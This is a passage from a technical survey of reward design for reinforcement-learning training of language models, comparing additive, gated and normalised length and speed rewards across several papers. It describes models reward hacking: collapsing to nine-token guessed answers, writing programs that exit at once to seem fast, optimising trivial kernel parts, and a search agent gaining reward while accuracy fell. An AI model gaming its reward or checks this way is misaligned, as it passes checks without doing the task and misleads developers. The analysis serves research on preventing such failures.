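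The printed formula also contradicts the paper's explanation of the collapse. The formula subtracts β·e from the reward for wrong answers, so the shortest wrong answers are penalised most, which would encourage a failing model to write more. The explanation relies on a penalty of β times the length, which would encourage the model to write less. If the code follows the formula, something else caused those three collapses.

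In the paper's wider comparison, all eight methods with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, as did one of the six without it. (That makes 14, although the paper describes 11 configurations.) One of the eight was a plain additive reward, c − 0.3·(tokens / limit), which ended at 68.0% with 561 tokens. This is clearer evidence, because the reward certainly penalises long wrong answers. But the paper's formula for another of the eight, GRPO-LEAD, which ended at 55.8%, gives every wrong answer a constant −1, so its length signal applies only to right answers.

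The paper attributes the damage partly to steady pressure in mixed groups and partly to groups in which every answer is wrong. The problem in all-wrong groups is that the advantages stay the same size while the length differences behind them shrink to nothing. The paper claims that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths converge, but its own proof for a group of two shows that they are always +1 and −1, and in a group of 16 none can exceed √15, or about 3.87. The same problem occurs in all-correct groups, so it could also explain why a gated run collapsed.

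Even the surviving gated run got much worse on harder tests, and checking only MATH-500 would have missed most of the decline. On OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems, its accuracy fell from 55.3% before training to 33.2% after. On AIME 2025, it went from solving 9 of the 30 problems to solving 3.

The paper's remedy is ACOER, a gated reward with two adjustments. First, it replaces the fixed length limit with a budget set at 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. Second, it adjusts the weight during training. The weight starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% at a time, but shrinks by 5% whenever average accuracy has dropped by more than 2 points over the last 100 steps. It stays between 0.01 and 0.5.

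ACOER scored 88.4% on MATH-500 using 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than the untrained model. It matched that model's 55.3% on OlympiadBench and solved 11 of the AIME problems. On the hardest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. GRPO with a reward for correctness alone kept 88.8% accuracy and still used 26% fewer tokens than the untrained model.

This appears to be a single ACOER run, and a plain gated reward survived one run out of two, so it is unclear whether the adjustments are why the ACOER run survived. The adjustable weight also cancels out in a group where every answer is correct, so cutting it from 0.5 to 0.01 does not reduce the pressure there.

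A monitoring result may be more useful than the method. In runs that later collapsed, the share of groups whose rewards were all identical rose above 0.5 about 200 steps before accuracy fell, while in stable runs it stayed below 0.35.

### How GR³ makes the length signal depend on success

Li, Lou and colleagues analyse the same normalisation for rewards that multiply the task score by a length factor. Write R for the task score, S for the length factor, and μR and μS for their averages in the group. An additive reward gives length the same weight in good and bad responses. Under the product R·S, a response differs from the group's mean by

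R·(S − μS) + μS·(R − μR) − cov,

where cov is the covariance of R and S, a single number for the whole group. (The first two terms multiply out to R·S − μR·μS, and the mean of R·S is μR·μS + cov.) The length term now carries a factor of R, so it vanishes for a response that scores 0.

For the four answers to the maths problem, GR³'s length factor with α = 0.33 is 0.62 for A, 0.83 for B, 0.68 for C and 0.97 for D. Their average is 0.77 and the covariance is −0.024:

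| Response | R·(S − μS) | μS·(R − μR) | −cov | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.153 | 0.387 | 0.024 | 0.258 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.057 | 0.387 | 0.024 | 0.468 | 1.26 |
| C | 0 | −0.387 | 0.024 | −0.363 | −0.98 |
| D | 0 | −0.387 | 0.024 | −0.363 | −0.98 |

C is 650 tokens longer than D and gets the same advantage. But the product offers no protection when every response has R = 1. The middle term and the covariance in the formula are then zero, leaving only S − μS, which the division magnifies.

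Li, Lou and colleagues therefore add a rule for choosing α. They imagine a response with the top task score and average length, and require that its advantage not be negative:

top score / (1 + α) ≥ the group's mean reward.

During a short trial phase, they measure how often this holds for different values of α, then take the largest value for which it holds at least 99.9% of the time. For maths and code, that value was 0.33.

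The rule can't work in an all-correct group. If one right answer is half the average length and the other is 1.5 times the average, they earn 0.858 and 0.669, which average 0.764. A right answer of average length would earn only 0.752. The length factor is convex, so the average reward exceeds the reward at the average length whenever the lengths differ. Li, Lou and colleagues discard all-correct groups.

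When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the rule gives a right answer of typical length a positive advantage, but a long one can still get a negative advantage. With 15 of 16 answers right and α = 0.33, this happens once the answer is roughly 27% longer than average. With 8 right, it would have to be about five times the average length.

The results are good. These are for a model with 7 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

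| | AIME 2025 accuracy | Tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.4% | 14,032 | 92.1% | 3,994 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 44.7% | 12,540 | 92.1% | 5,006 |
| GR³ | 46.9% | 8,582 | 94.0% | 1,764 |

On programming tasks, the same model scored slightly lower with GR³ than with ordinary GRPO (41.6% against 42.4% on LiveCodeBench) but used about a third fewer tokens. Li, Lou and colleagues suggest that GR³ can improve accuracy because a shorter response concentrates the learning signal on the steps that matter, but they do not test this directly.

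The GR³ experiments also included chat models, trained with a neural scorer in place of an answer key. Ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, from 77.2 to 90.6, but doubled the average response from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. GR³ reached 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens. The experiments also tested a gated length penalty that applied only above a threshold score. Every threshold tested led to overly short responses and lower task rewards than ordinary GRPO.

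The settings for the chat experiment list α as 0.00133, about 250 times smaller than for maths. At that strength, halving an average response raises its reward by 0.07%. So small an incentive seems unlikely to have halved the length unless normalisation magnified it. The sigmoid that Li, Lou and colleagues apply to the scores is nearly flat at the top, so as the model improves, the responses in a group may all score close to 1, and their rewards would then differ mainly by length. That would fit their observation that responses grew at first and then became shorter, but they attribute this to the product, which they say puts quality first and length second.

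The half-gate from Kimi k1.5 is the only reward whose results they left out, because training collapsed. They attribute the collapse to its lack of a gate, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. Suppose a group has four wrong answers with evenly spaced lengths. From shortest to longest, the half-gate gives them rewards of 0, 0, −0.17w and −0.5w, which GRPO turns into advantages of 0.82, 0.82, 0 and −1.63, whatever w is. The two shortest wrong answers therefore get nearly as large an advantage as a right answer in a half-correct group. But without published figures, readers can't tell how the collapse unfolded.

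### Remedies

Without the division by the standard deviation, w again controls how strongly efficiency affects the advantages. At w = 0.1, the four right answers at the start of this section would get advantages of −0.05, −0.02, 0.02 and 0.05. A long right answer can still fall below the mean of a mostly correct group, but the developer can reduce the effect by choosing a smaller w.

Another option is to normalise correctness and efficiency separately and then add the results, as *GDPO* does. The efficiency weight keeps its effect because it is applied after normalisation, so the four answers' advantages would range from −0.13 to 0.13. However, the efficiency advantages still don't shrink when the savings do.

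Separate normalisation leaves open which responses to compare. If failures count as having zero efficiency, they pull down the average, and every efficient success gets an extra boost for not being a failure. DDCA compares lengths only among the correct responses. Their length advantages then add up to zero, so the length term can shift probability between right answers without favouring or penalising them overall. A long right answer can still end up with a negative total. With 15 of 16 right, each success gets only 0.26 for correctness, so one that is two standard deviations longer than the average success falls below zero once the length weight w exceeds 0.13.

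DRPO goes further and gives right answers no negative signal at all. It raises the probability of every right answer, in proportion to the weight

exp(e/λ) / (average of exp(e/λ) over the right answers),

and lowers the probability of wrong answers regardless of their length. In the example with 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, and with a limit of 8,000, the weights are 1.21, 1.06 and 0.73 at λ = 0.5 and 1.85, 0.99 and 0.15 at λ = 0.1. One extra token changes a weight by about 0.1% at most, so small differences stay small. A long right answer can still lose ground, since all the probabilities must add up to 1 and a short answer may get a push twelve times as strong.

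Li, Chen and colleagues tested DRPO on models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. Averaged over four sets of maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses became 51% shorter and its performance fell by 2.6%. Arora and Zanette's method shortened responses by 38% and lowered performance by 7.1%. Each figure is relative to the same training procedure without a length reward, which makes the comparison fairer because DRPO also replaces GRPO's objective. The gains were largest on easy questions. On AIME, the smallest model lost so much accuracy at every setting of λ that its overall score was negative. That score weighs a relative loss of accuracy ten times as heavily as an equal relative reduction in length.

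Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, keep GRPO but recalculate the weight for every group. They first estimate the length at which a question's answers are most likely to be right. If μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of all the lengths in the group, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those of the right answers, the estimate is

(σ₁²·μ₂ − σ₂²·μ₁) / (σ₁² − σ₂²),

assuming that both sets of lengths follow bell curves and that the right answers vary less. If all answers average 600 tokens with a standard deviation of 300, and right ones average 500 with a standard deviation of 200, the best length is 420 tokens. Right answers lose reward only for the tokens beyond that point, and wrong answers always earn 0.

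The penalty per extra token is as large as it can be without giving any right answer a negative advantage:

share of wrong answers / (average length term − lowest length term).

The length term is minus the number of excess tokens. Suppose A is 600 tokens over the best length and B is at the best length. The length terms of A, B, C and D are then −600, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of −150. The penalty per token is the share of wrong answers, 0.5, divided by the gap between A's length term and the average, 450, which gives 0.0011. A earns 0.33, which equals the group's mean, so its advantage is zero and training neither encourages nor discourages it. When every answer is right, the share of wrong answers is zero, so the penalty is zero and the group has no effect on training.

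Hu and colleagues report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model used 48% fewer tokens on average over three maths benchmarks, while accuracy rose from 60.7% to 61.9%. Part of that gain, the rise from 24.2% to 25.0% on AIME 2025, comes from one extra right response out of 120. Accuracy was 57.5% with a fixed penalty instead of the adjustable one, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cap. The fixed penalty was 0.001 per token, so a right answer 1,000 tokens over the best length got no more reward than a wrong one.

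A simpler way to stop the pressure is to give every right answer below a target length the same efficiency bonus. Once all the responses in an all-correct group are under the target, their rewards are identical and their advantages are zero. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* makes a similar argument and reports no collapse among the threshold-based rewards it tested. But while some responses are over the target, normalisation acts on them at full strength.

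The table applies these remedies to the four right answers, with w = 0.1 where the method has a weight:

| Remedy | Signals to the four right answers | Can a mixed group discourage a right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard GRPO) | −1.34 to 1.34 | Yes |
| No division by the standard deviation | −0.05 to 0.05 | Yes |
| Separate normalisation | −0.13 to 0.13 | Yes |
| Separate weights for right answers (DRPO, λ = 0.5) | 0.28 to 2.09 | Not directly |
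| Calibrated α, all-correct groups discarded (GR³) | None | Yes, if it is longer than average |
| Capped penalty (SmartThinker) | None | No |

Discarding all-correct groups removes the only groups in which efficiency is purely a tie-breaker. These groups come from the questions where a model can most safely be brief. At a success rate of 0.95, 44% of groups of 16 are all correct and would be discarded. The model then has to learn brevity from questions it sometimes gets wrong and apply it to the easy ones. The MATH-500 results for GR³ suggest that a model can do this.

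A developer can also postpone the length pressure until the model is accurate, as "lazy" length penalties such as Short-RL's do. The weight has to be exactly zero during the delay. Any positive weight has its full effect in an all-correct group, so starting with a small one, as ACOER does, is not enough. If the developer keeps standard GRPO, the pressure starts when the model is most accurate and all-correct groups are most common.

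## Experiments with and without the gate

The clearest way to test a gate is to train the same model on the same data several times, changing only the rule that combines the rewards. The results for GR³ and ACOER don't isolate the gate, because both methods add other adjustments. Li, Woo and colleagues compared about a dozen combination rules under otherwise equal conditions and proved two theorems about what the rules should do.

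### Two theorems about three behaviours

Their theorems concern a single question and a policy that chooses among three behaviours: hard, easy and useless. The task reward c and the secondary reward e are each 1 or 0. In the simpler version of this model described earlier, no behaviour could earn both rewards. Here both the hard and the easy one sometimes do:

| Behaviour | Earns both | Earns c only | Earns e only | Earns neither |
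|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | η | (1 − η)·ρ | 0 | (1 − η)·(1 − ρ) |
| Easy | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Useless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

η is the chance that a response earns both rewards, and ρ is the chance that the hard behaviour succeeds when it doesn't. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the hard behaviour succeeds 91% of the time and the easy one 10% of the time. Under c + e, the hard behaviour averages 0.91 + 0.10 = 1.01 and the easy one 0.10 + 1 = 1.10. Under the gated reward c·(1 + e), the averages are 1.01 and 0.20.

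The first theorem covers symmetric rules, which give the same total if we swap the two rewards, as c + e does. The rule must also give a higher total for one reward than for none, and at least as high a total for both as for one. Under such a rule, GRPO drives the probability of the easy behaviour towards 1. This holds for any η and ρ below 1, any learning rate, any group of two or more responses and any starting policy that gives every behaviour some chance. It happens because an easy response that doesn't earn both rewards always earns one, while a hard response that doesn't earn both earns one only with probability ρ. A response's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so easy responses have a higher advantage on average.

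The second theorem concerns Trust-Anchored Gating, the gate that Li, Woo and colleagues propose. Its reward is c·(1 + w·e) / (1 + w), the conditional bonus divided by a constant. Under this reward, GRPO drives the probability of the hard behaviour towards 1 for any positive w, as long as ρ > 0 and η < 1. A response that earns only e scores 0, the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive.

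Both theorems describe the average update, without sampling noise, and show where training ends but not how long it takes. With the values above and a policy that starts out nine times as likely to choose the hard behaviour as the easy one, training on c + e takes about 10,000 updates to make the easy behaviour 99% likely. Training with the gate takes about 400 updates to make the hard behaviour 99% likely.

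A more restrictive assumption of the second theorem is that both behaviours earn both rewards equally often. In this model, the easy behaviour can never succeed more efficiently but less often than the other. The theorem therefore does not rule out the case described earlier, in which a gated reward favours a hasty policy over a careful one that succeeds more often.

The definition of multi-reward hacking covers this case. A combined reward shows multi-reward hacking if its best policy does worse on the true objective than some other policy that earns less combined reward. The fault is in the combination, since each reward may be sound by itself. If only success matters, the reward c + e shows multi-reward hacking in the three-behaviour model whenever ρ is above 0. If the true objective is 0.9c + 0.1e, it does so when ρ is above one ninth. A gated reward whose best policy is the hasty one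 also shows multi-reward hacking if only success matters.

### Nine-token answers

For the main experiments, Li, Woo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, two small open models, on hard maths problems for 500 steps. The secondary reward was 1 for any response under 200 tokens and 0 otherwise, and the gate used w = 1. They tested each model on 1,498 other problems. In the results for Qwen3-4B, pass@4 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts:

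| Training reward | pass@4 | Accuracy of one response | Average tokens | Right and under 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 0.049 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 0.503 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Additive, equal weights | 0.220 | 0.207 | 9 | 0.207 |
| Additive, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.200 | 9 | 0.200 |
| min(c, e) | 0.219 | 0.205 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Constraint on brevity | 0.222 | 0.206 | 9 | 0.206 |
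| Gate | 0.581 | 0.438 | 175 | 0.332 |

A nine-token response contains only a boxed number. One example problem, given to the smaller model, is to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. The version trained on correctness alone calculated the correct answer, 4, in 205 tokens, while the version trained with the additive reward wrote only that the answer was 1. The gated version reached 4 with a shorter calculation.

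Training with the gate made Qwen3-4B's responses 44% shorter than correctness-only training did, but it lowered accuracy by 5 points on pass@4 and 6.5 points on single responses. The average reward, c·(1 + e), was still higher with the gate, at 0.438 + 0.332 = 0.770 compared with 0.503 + 0.118 = 0.621. The second theorem does not cover this case, in which a model gets more reward while solving fewer problems.

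Wrong answers also became shorter, although the gate gives no reward for brevity when the answer is wrong. Short wrong answers made up 8% of responses after correctness-only training and 37% after gated training. A model can't predict which attempts will fail, so training it to write briefly shortens both correct and wrong answers.

The untrained model scored low, but its responses averaged 497 tokens against a limit of 512, so the limit probably cut off many of its solutions. Even bare guessing scored higher. Accuracy in the additive run rose from 0.049 to 0.207, so the run is not reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which compares a model with its own starting point. The additive run's failure is visible only in comparison with correctness-only training.

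### Small weights, minimums and constraints

Li, Woo and colleagues also tested a secondary reward unrelated to efficiency. To imitate a flaw in a grading program, it gave a reward of 1 for any negative final answer. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. With equal weights, the additive reward led both models to give negative answers almost every time. With the gate, both models did about as well as when rewarded for correctness alone.

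Giving the secondary reward a weight of 0.1 and correctness 0.9 worked in only one of four cases, as these pass@4 scores show:

| Secondary reward | Model | Correctness only | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative answer | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.481 | 0.040 | 0.494 |
| Negative answer | Qwen3-4B | 0.634 | 0.616 | 0.632 |
| Brevity | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.481 | 0.202 | 0.453 |
| Brevity | Qwen3-4B | 0.634 | 0.213 | 0.581 |

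The negative-answer reward worked on the larger model even though that model started with a lower success rate than the smaller one (0.048 against 0.068), so initial success rate doesn't explain the difference. The larger model may have been quicker to learn how to solve the problems. Luck is a less likely explanation, because a method that ignored the secondary reward in a random half of the groups also collapsed on the smaller model and worked on the larger. A developer who tuned the weight on Qwen3-4B with the negative-answer reward would have had no warning that it would fail on Qwen3-1.7B.

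The collapse of min(c, e) has a different cause. This reward gives nothing for a correct answer of 200 tokens or more, because efficiency is zero at that length. After correctness-only training, Qwen3-4B gave an answer that was both correct and short 11.8% of the time. A bare guess was correct 20.5% of the time and always short, so guessing earns more than ordinary problem-solving under min(c, e). The gated model gave correct, short answers 33.2% of the time, which would have earned more than guessing even under min(c, e), but training with min(c, e) never found that policy. The gate also rewards long correct answers, so the model could first learn to solve the problems and then shorten its solutions.

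The constrained baseline also collapsed in these maths experiments. It required at least half of the responses to earn the secondary reward but set no minimum for correctness, which is the quantity a developer who puts success first would need to constrain. Its reward was c + ν·e, where the multiplier ν started at 0.5, rose while fewer than half of the responses earned e, and fell once more than half did. After the secondary reward took over, ν dropped to zero within about twenty steps, and the rest of the run trained on correctness alone. Even so, the brevity run for Qwen3-4B ended with responses of nine tokens. Its pass@4 of 0.222 was barely above its single-response accuracy of 0.206, so the model was making nearly the same guess every time. GRPO provides no learning signal when all the rewards in a group are identical, which may be why the model never recovered.

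This result suggests that removing a bad incentive after a collapse may come too late. It provides little evidence about the constrained method described earlier, which requires a minimum success rate and then maximises efficiency.

### Fast programs and programs that do nothing

In a second set of experiments, the models wrote programs and c was 1 if a program passed every test. Li, Woo and colleagues added a test with a large input to each problem, so that slow methods would take noticeably longer. The secondary reward was 1 if the slowest test that the program ran took less than 60 milliseconds. "Faster than the reference" in the table means that a program was correct and beat a human-written solution:

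| Model and reward | pass@4 | Average running time | Correct and faster than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, correctness only | 0.325 | 359 ms | 0.103 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, additive | 0.096 | 12 ms | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, gate | 0.355 | 307 ms | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness only | 0.593 | 486 ms | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-4B, additive | 0.350 | 63 ms | 0.201 |
| Qwen3-4B, gate | 0.595 | 434 ms | 0.215 |

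The gate preserved correctness at both model sizes, and it sometimes led to better programs. In one example, a model trained with the gate replaced a pair of nested loops with a single pass over the data. But average running times fell by only 11% to 14%, and the smaller model wrote no more programs that were both fast and correct than it did after correctness-only training.

For Qwen3-4B, the additive reward produced almost as many fast, correct programs as the gate did (0.201 against 0.215). The test set contains only 185 problems, so that difference could easily be chance. The gate's advantage here is mainly for developers who can also use programs slower than the reference, because the additive model solved far fewer problems overall.

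The way the experimenters measured speed also created an unusually strong incentive to fail under the additive reward. A program reached the large test, which was the slowest, only after passing all the others, so a wrong program that failed early skipped it and could easily count as fast. For the same reason, average running times can be compared only between models that solve about the same number of problems.

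In a stricter version, the secondary reward required a program to finish within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. The additive models learned to write programs that exit almost immediately. The smaller additive model had a pass@4 of 0.000 and the larger had 0.108, compared with 0.335 and 0.585 for the gated models.

### Choosing the reward to trust

A gate makes one reward the condition for the others. Li, Woo and colleagues call this reward the anchor, and they propose a way to choose it when the developer isn't sure which reward should take priority. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has drifted from the original, and choose the reward that caused the least drift. They then discard the copies and start the real training from the original model.

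To measure drift, they have each trained copy generate responses, then average the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the copy and the original give each token. This is the reverse KL divergence per token. It is large when the copy often writes things that the original would almost never write, such as a bare guess in place of a solution. Measuring the same ratio on the original's responses works less well, because the original hardly ever produces the new behaviour. In the brevity experiment on Qwen3-4B, using the original's responses would have led them to choose the wrong reward.

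The method picked correctness in all eight comparisons across the two Qwen models, and the other reward caused between 2.8 and 23 times as much drift. The lowest ratio, 2.8, is less secure than it looks, because drift can vary by a factor of almost two when the reward is the same. It comes from Qwen3-4B on maths, where the negative-answer reward gave a drift of 1.46, while training on correctness gave 0.52 in one setting and 1.01 in the other.

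Low drift shows that the behaviour a reward encourages was already common, not that the reward is trustworthy. In the three-behaviour model, the drift after full training is the negative logarithm of the original policy's probability of the winning behaviour. If the original policy chose the easy behaviour 60% of the time and the hard one 10%, the drifts would be 0.51 and 2.30, and the method would choose the secondary reward as the anchor.

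A reward that gives every response the same score would do even better in this comparison. All its advantages would be zero, so the copy would never change and its drift would be zero. If it became the anchor, the gate would always be open and the remaining rewards would just be added together. Li, Woo and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true objective, and they assume that at least one of the rewards has no improbable shortcut. A developer who already knows that success comes first can skip this step and make c the anchor.

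### A gate on the quality of reasoning

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, tested a gate whose secondary objective is the quality of a mathematical proof. A language model acts as judge, deciding whether the proof is right (c) and scoring its reasoning from 1 to 5 (q). The reward for a right proof is

0.6 + 0.4·min(1, q/4),

and a wrong proof earns 0. The gate is there because a wrong proof can sound convincing, especially when the question states the conclusion and the model can copy it.

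They compared this hard gate with a soft one, which lets wrong proofs earn some reward, and with a plain weighted sum. All three versions used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and gave it solutions to earlier parts of each problem during training:

| Version | Accuracy | Average reasoning score | Wrong proofs scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 45.65% | 3.89 | 0.0% |
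| Soft gate | 41.30% | 3.45 | 18.7% |
| No gate | 39.13% | 3.21 | 34.2% |

The test set has only 46 problems, so the hard gate's lead amounts to two problems over the soft gate and three over no gate. The hard gate also benefited from tuning, since its 45.65% is the best result from the nine combinations of the formula's two constants that Tu and colleagues tried. The other eight scored between 39.4% and 42.8%, with an average of 41.6%. Both ungated versions also score in this lower range, which suggests that changing the constants matters about as much as removing the gate, though Tu and colleagues interpret it as support for the gate.

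They treat the last column as the rate of reward hacking, and the 0% does not look like a measurement. The judge scores in whole numbers, so if no wrong proof scored 3 or more, every wrong proof scored at most 2. Even if every right proof scored 5, the average over all the test responses would then be at most

0.4565 × 5 + 0.5435 × 2 = 3.37.

The judge may give a wrong proof at most 3, so the reported average of 3.89 requires nearly all the wrong proofs to have scored exactly 3. More probably, the 0% means that no wrong proof earned a reward for its reasoning, which a hard gate guarantees whatever the model writes. The 0% therefore can't show that the gate made the model produce fewer convincing but wrong proofs.

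### A search agent whose score kept rising

The experiments so far used rewards designed for those experiments. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an additive reward that went wrong during an attempt to build a working system, a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. The reward started with the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, added points for answers supported by the retrieved text, and subtracted points for extra searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

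The reward and the accuracy rose together at first. Around step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of test questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to about 19.9%. The agent now made about one search per question, and its answers looked well supported. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma doubled the maximum response length in case truncation had caused this, but the next run collapsed at step 1,416.

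Verma then multiplied the four extra terms by F·σ(F), where F is the overlap score and σ is the sigmoid function. This factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an overlap of one half and 0.73 for a perfect match. The gate is soft because a partly right answer still earns part of the bonus. Verma reports that the agent no longer gained reward by getting worse.

One such case is enough to show that the failure happens in practice, even when every part of the reward seemed sensible and nobody was trying to cause it. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, and because Verma also changed other parts of the training between versions of the agent, we can't conclude that the gate fixed the problem.

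Verma's report also has inconsistencies. Verma writes that the reward was still rising at step 1,302, but the accompanying table lists that step as an outright collapse with runaway response lengths. In a later comparison, a version without the gate performed worse but did not collapse, while the version rewarded for correctness alone collapsed. Two evaluations of the final agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of about 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma acknowledges that the conflict is unresolved. That gap is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% that Verma uses as evidence of reward hacking.

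### Other models and repeated runs

The strongest evidence for the gate comes from the experiment with the negative-answer reward. Li, Woo and colleagues repeated it on Qwen3-30B-A3B and on two models from another family, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy collapsed in all five models tested with the equal-weight additive reward, while the gate kept all five at about the accuracy of correctness-only training. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the additive run looked normal for most of training before its accuracy fell to 0.044, so a shorter run would not have shown the failure.

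Brevity is closer to what developers actually want, and there the results are less uniform. The table gives the accuracy of single responses:

| Model | Correctness only | Additive, equal weights | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.310 | 0.119 | 0.282 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.503 | 0.207 | 0.438 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.708 | 0.579 | 0.663 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.766 | 0.26 to 0.29 | 0.657 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.766 | 0.55 to 0.62 | 0.627 |

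The gate did better than the additive reward on every model, but on Llama-3.1-8B its lead was small and it scored 14 points lower than correctness alone. The constrained baseline failed on the Qwen models but kept its accuracy above 0.6 on both Llama models.

The Llama experiments also happen to show how much chance affects the results. One of the other baselines passes each reward through a sigmoid and adds the logarithms. When both rewards are either 0 or 1, this is the additive reward on a different scale, and GRPO's normalisation removes the scale. The two methods should therefore train identically apart from random variation. They gave nearly the same results on the Qwen models, but on Llama-3.1-8B with the brevity reward, the additive run kept an accuracy of at least 0.55 while the sigmoid run collapsed to below 0.30. Li, Woo and colleagues put the noise in their test scores at about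 0.02, but that figure clearly doesn't include variation between training runs. They don't say how many times they ran each configuration.

Li, Woo and colleagues also used simpler secondary rewards than most efficiency scores. A response of 199 tokens earned as much as one of 9, so the model had no further incentive to shorten an answer once it was under the threshold. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* used a graded score, which keeps rewarding shorter answers, and the gated run that collapsed there still looked healthy at step 400. Li, Woo and colleagues stopped at step 500, which may have been too early to see a similar collapse.

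In all three works, the people who proposed the gate also ran the tests and chose how to set up the alternatives. This matters most where an alternative has many possible versions, as with constraints, or where the proposed method received more tuning, as in the comparison by Tu and colleagues. It matters less for the equal-weight additive reward, which has few settings to get wrong, though equal weights are also the easiest version to beat. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 make a fairer comparison, but those results cover only the two smaller Qwen models.

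## Which kinds of reward hacking the gate prevents

Most of the experiments so far scored the trained models with the same kind of check that had rewarded them, such as an answer key or a set of tests. They show that a gate can keep a model passing the check. Whether it also keeps the model doing the task is a further question, and the argument that it does has four premises:

1. Training favours whatever raises the reward.
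2. Efficiency is easier to raise than correctness.
3. A gated reward pays for efficiency only when the correctness check passes.
4. The check passes only when the task is done.

If all four premises hold, a model cannot earn reward for efficiency unless it completes the task. The last two premises are enough to establish this, and the first two explain why it matters, because they imply that a model trained without a gate will drift towards failures that use few resources. The conclusion applies only to single attempts, so a policy can still give up some successes to use fewer resources on the remaining attempts.

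### What training finds first

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collect 26 accounts of algorithms that surprised the people who worked on them. Some algorithms did what their task literally specified but not what people intended, while others found better solutions than people knew of. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo defied convention with a move against Lee Sedol and went on to win. Both kinds of surprise happen because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, whether or not anyone had thought of it. Dharna and colleagues chose these accounts because they were surprising, so they are weak evidence of how often training finds an exploit.

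Training doesn't always find the highest reward, either. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, trained models to write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. The model receives a working program written with PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and has to produce a faster version. Its reward is

c + c·speedup,

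where speedup is the running time of the original divided by that of the new version, up to a maximum of 3. This is the gated reward c·(1 + w·e) with e = speedup/3 and w = 3.

The share of attempts that were correct and at least as fast as the original rose steadily during training, but the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast stopped rising after about 100 steps. The model had learned to rewrite a trivial part of the program and leave the rest to PyTorch. In one example, its kernel accounted for 0.014% of the running time. Such an attempt receives a reward of about 2, while a real 1.2-fold speedup receives 2.2, so the model had little to gain from the harder work. Training favours the higher-reward responses among those the model already produces occasionally, which is a weaker claim than the premise but enough for the argument.

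Whether efficiency is easier to improve than correctness depends on the measure. Brevity is clearly easier to improve, as the nine-token answers showed, but running speed seems harder. On the second level of KernelBench, a standard set of kernel tasks, the larger of Liu and colleagues' two models wrote correct programs that at least matched the original's speed in 49.2% of attempts, but it doubled the speed in only 2.1%.

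Feng, Yang and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter coding model on the fastest correct program they had for each training problem. On the harder of two benchmarks, its success rate rose from 77.2% to 83.2%, but its efficiency score fell from 74.8 to 66.4. They suggest that the few correct solutions to hard problems were mostly slow, brute-force ones.

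A program can easily be fast without doing the task, since one that returns immediately is faster than any that does the work. So the premise holds both for attempts that don't have to do the task and for attempts that only appear to do it.

### Speed that counts only after the tests

By definition, a gated reward gives credit for efficiency only after the correctness check passes. This can fail only if the code doesn't match the definition.

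Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MusaCoder*, call their reward for kernels "correctness-gated". A program that doesn't compile, crashes or fails every test earns −1. One that passes a share q of the tests earns −0.5 + 0.5q, which stays below 0 until q reaches 1. A program that passes them all earns

1 + λ·min(max(speedup − 1, 0), cap),

where λ is the weight on speed. Merely matching the original earns no bonus here, whereas under Liu and colleagues' formula it earns a full point.

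*AMDKernelVault* (2026) describes its reward as hierarchical, but the printed formula simply adds 0.4 for a kernel that compiles, 1.0 for correct output and up to 1.5 for speed. If the code rewarded speed without requiring correctness, a kernel that compiles but gives wrong output could earn 1.9, more than the 1.4 for a correct kernel with no speedup. Anyone who reuses the formula needs to state explicitly that the speed reward requires correct output.

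### When a cheat passes the check

The weakest premise is that a pass means the task was done. The check is itself a proxy. A set of tests covers a limited number of inputs, and a program can pass by storing the expected outputs for those inputs instead of computing them, which programmers call hard-coding. Here are three invented programs, scored with w = 0.5:

| Program | Does the task | Passes the tests | e | Correctness only | Additive reward | Gated reward |
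|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
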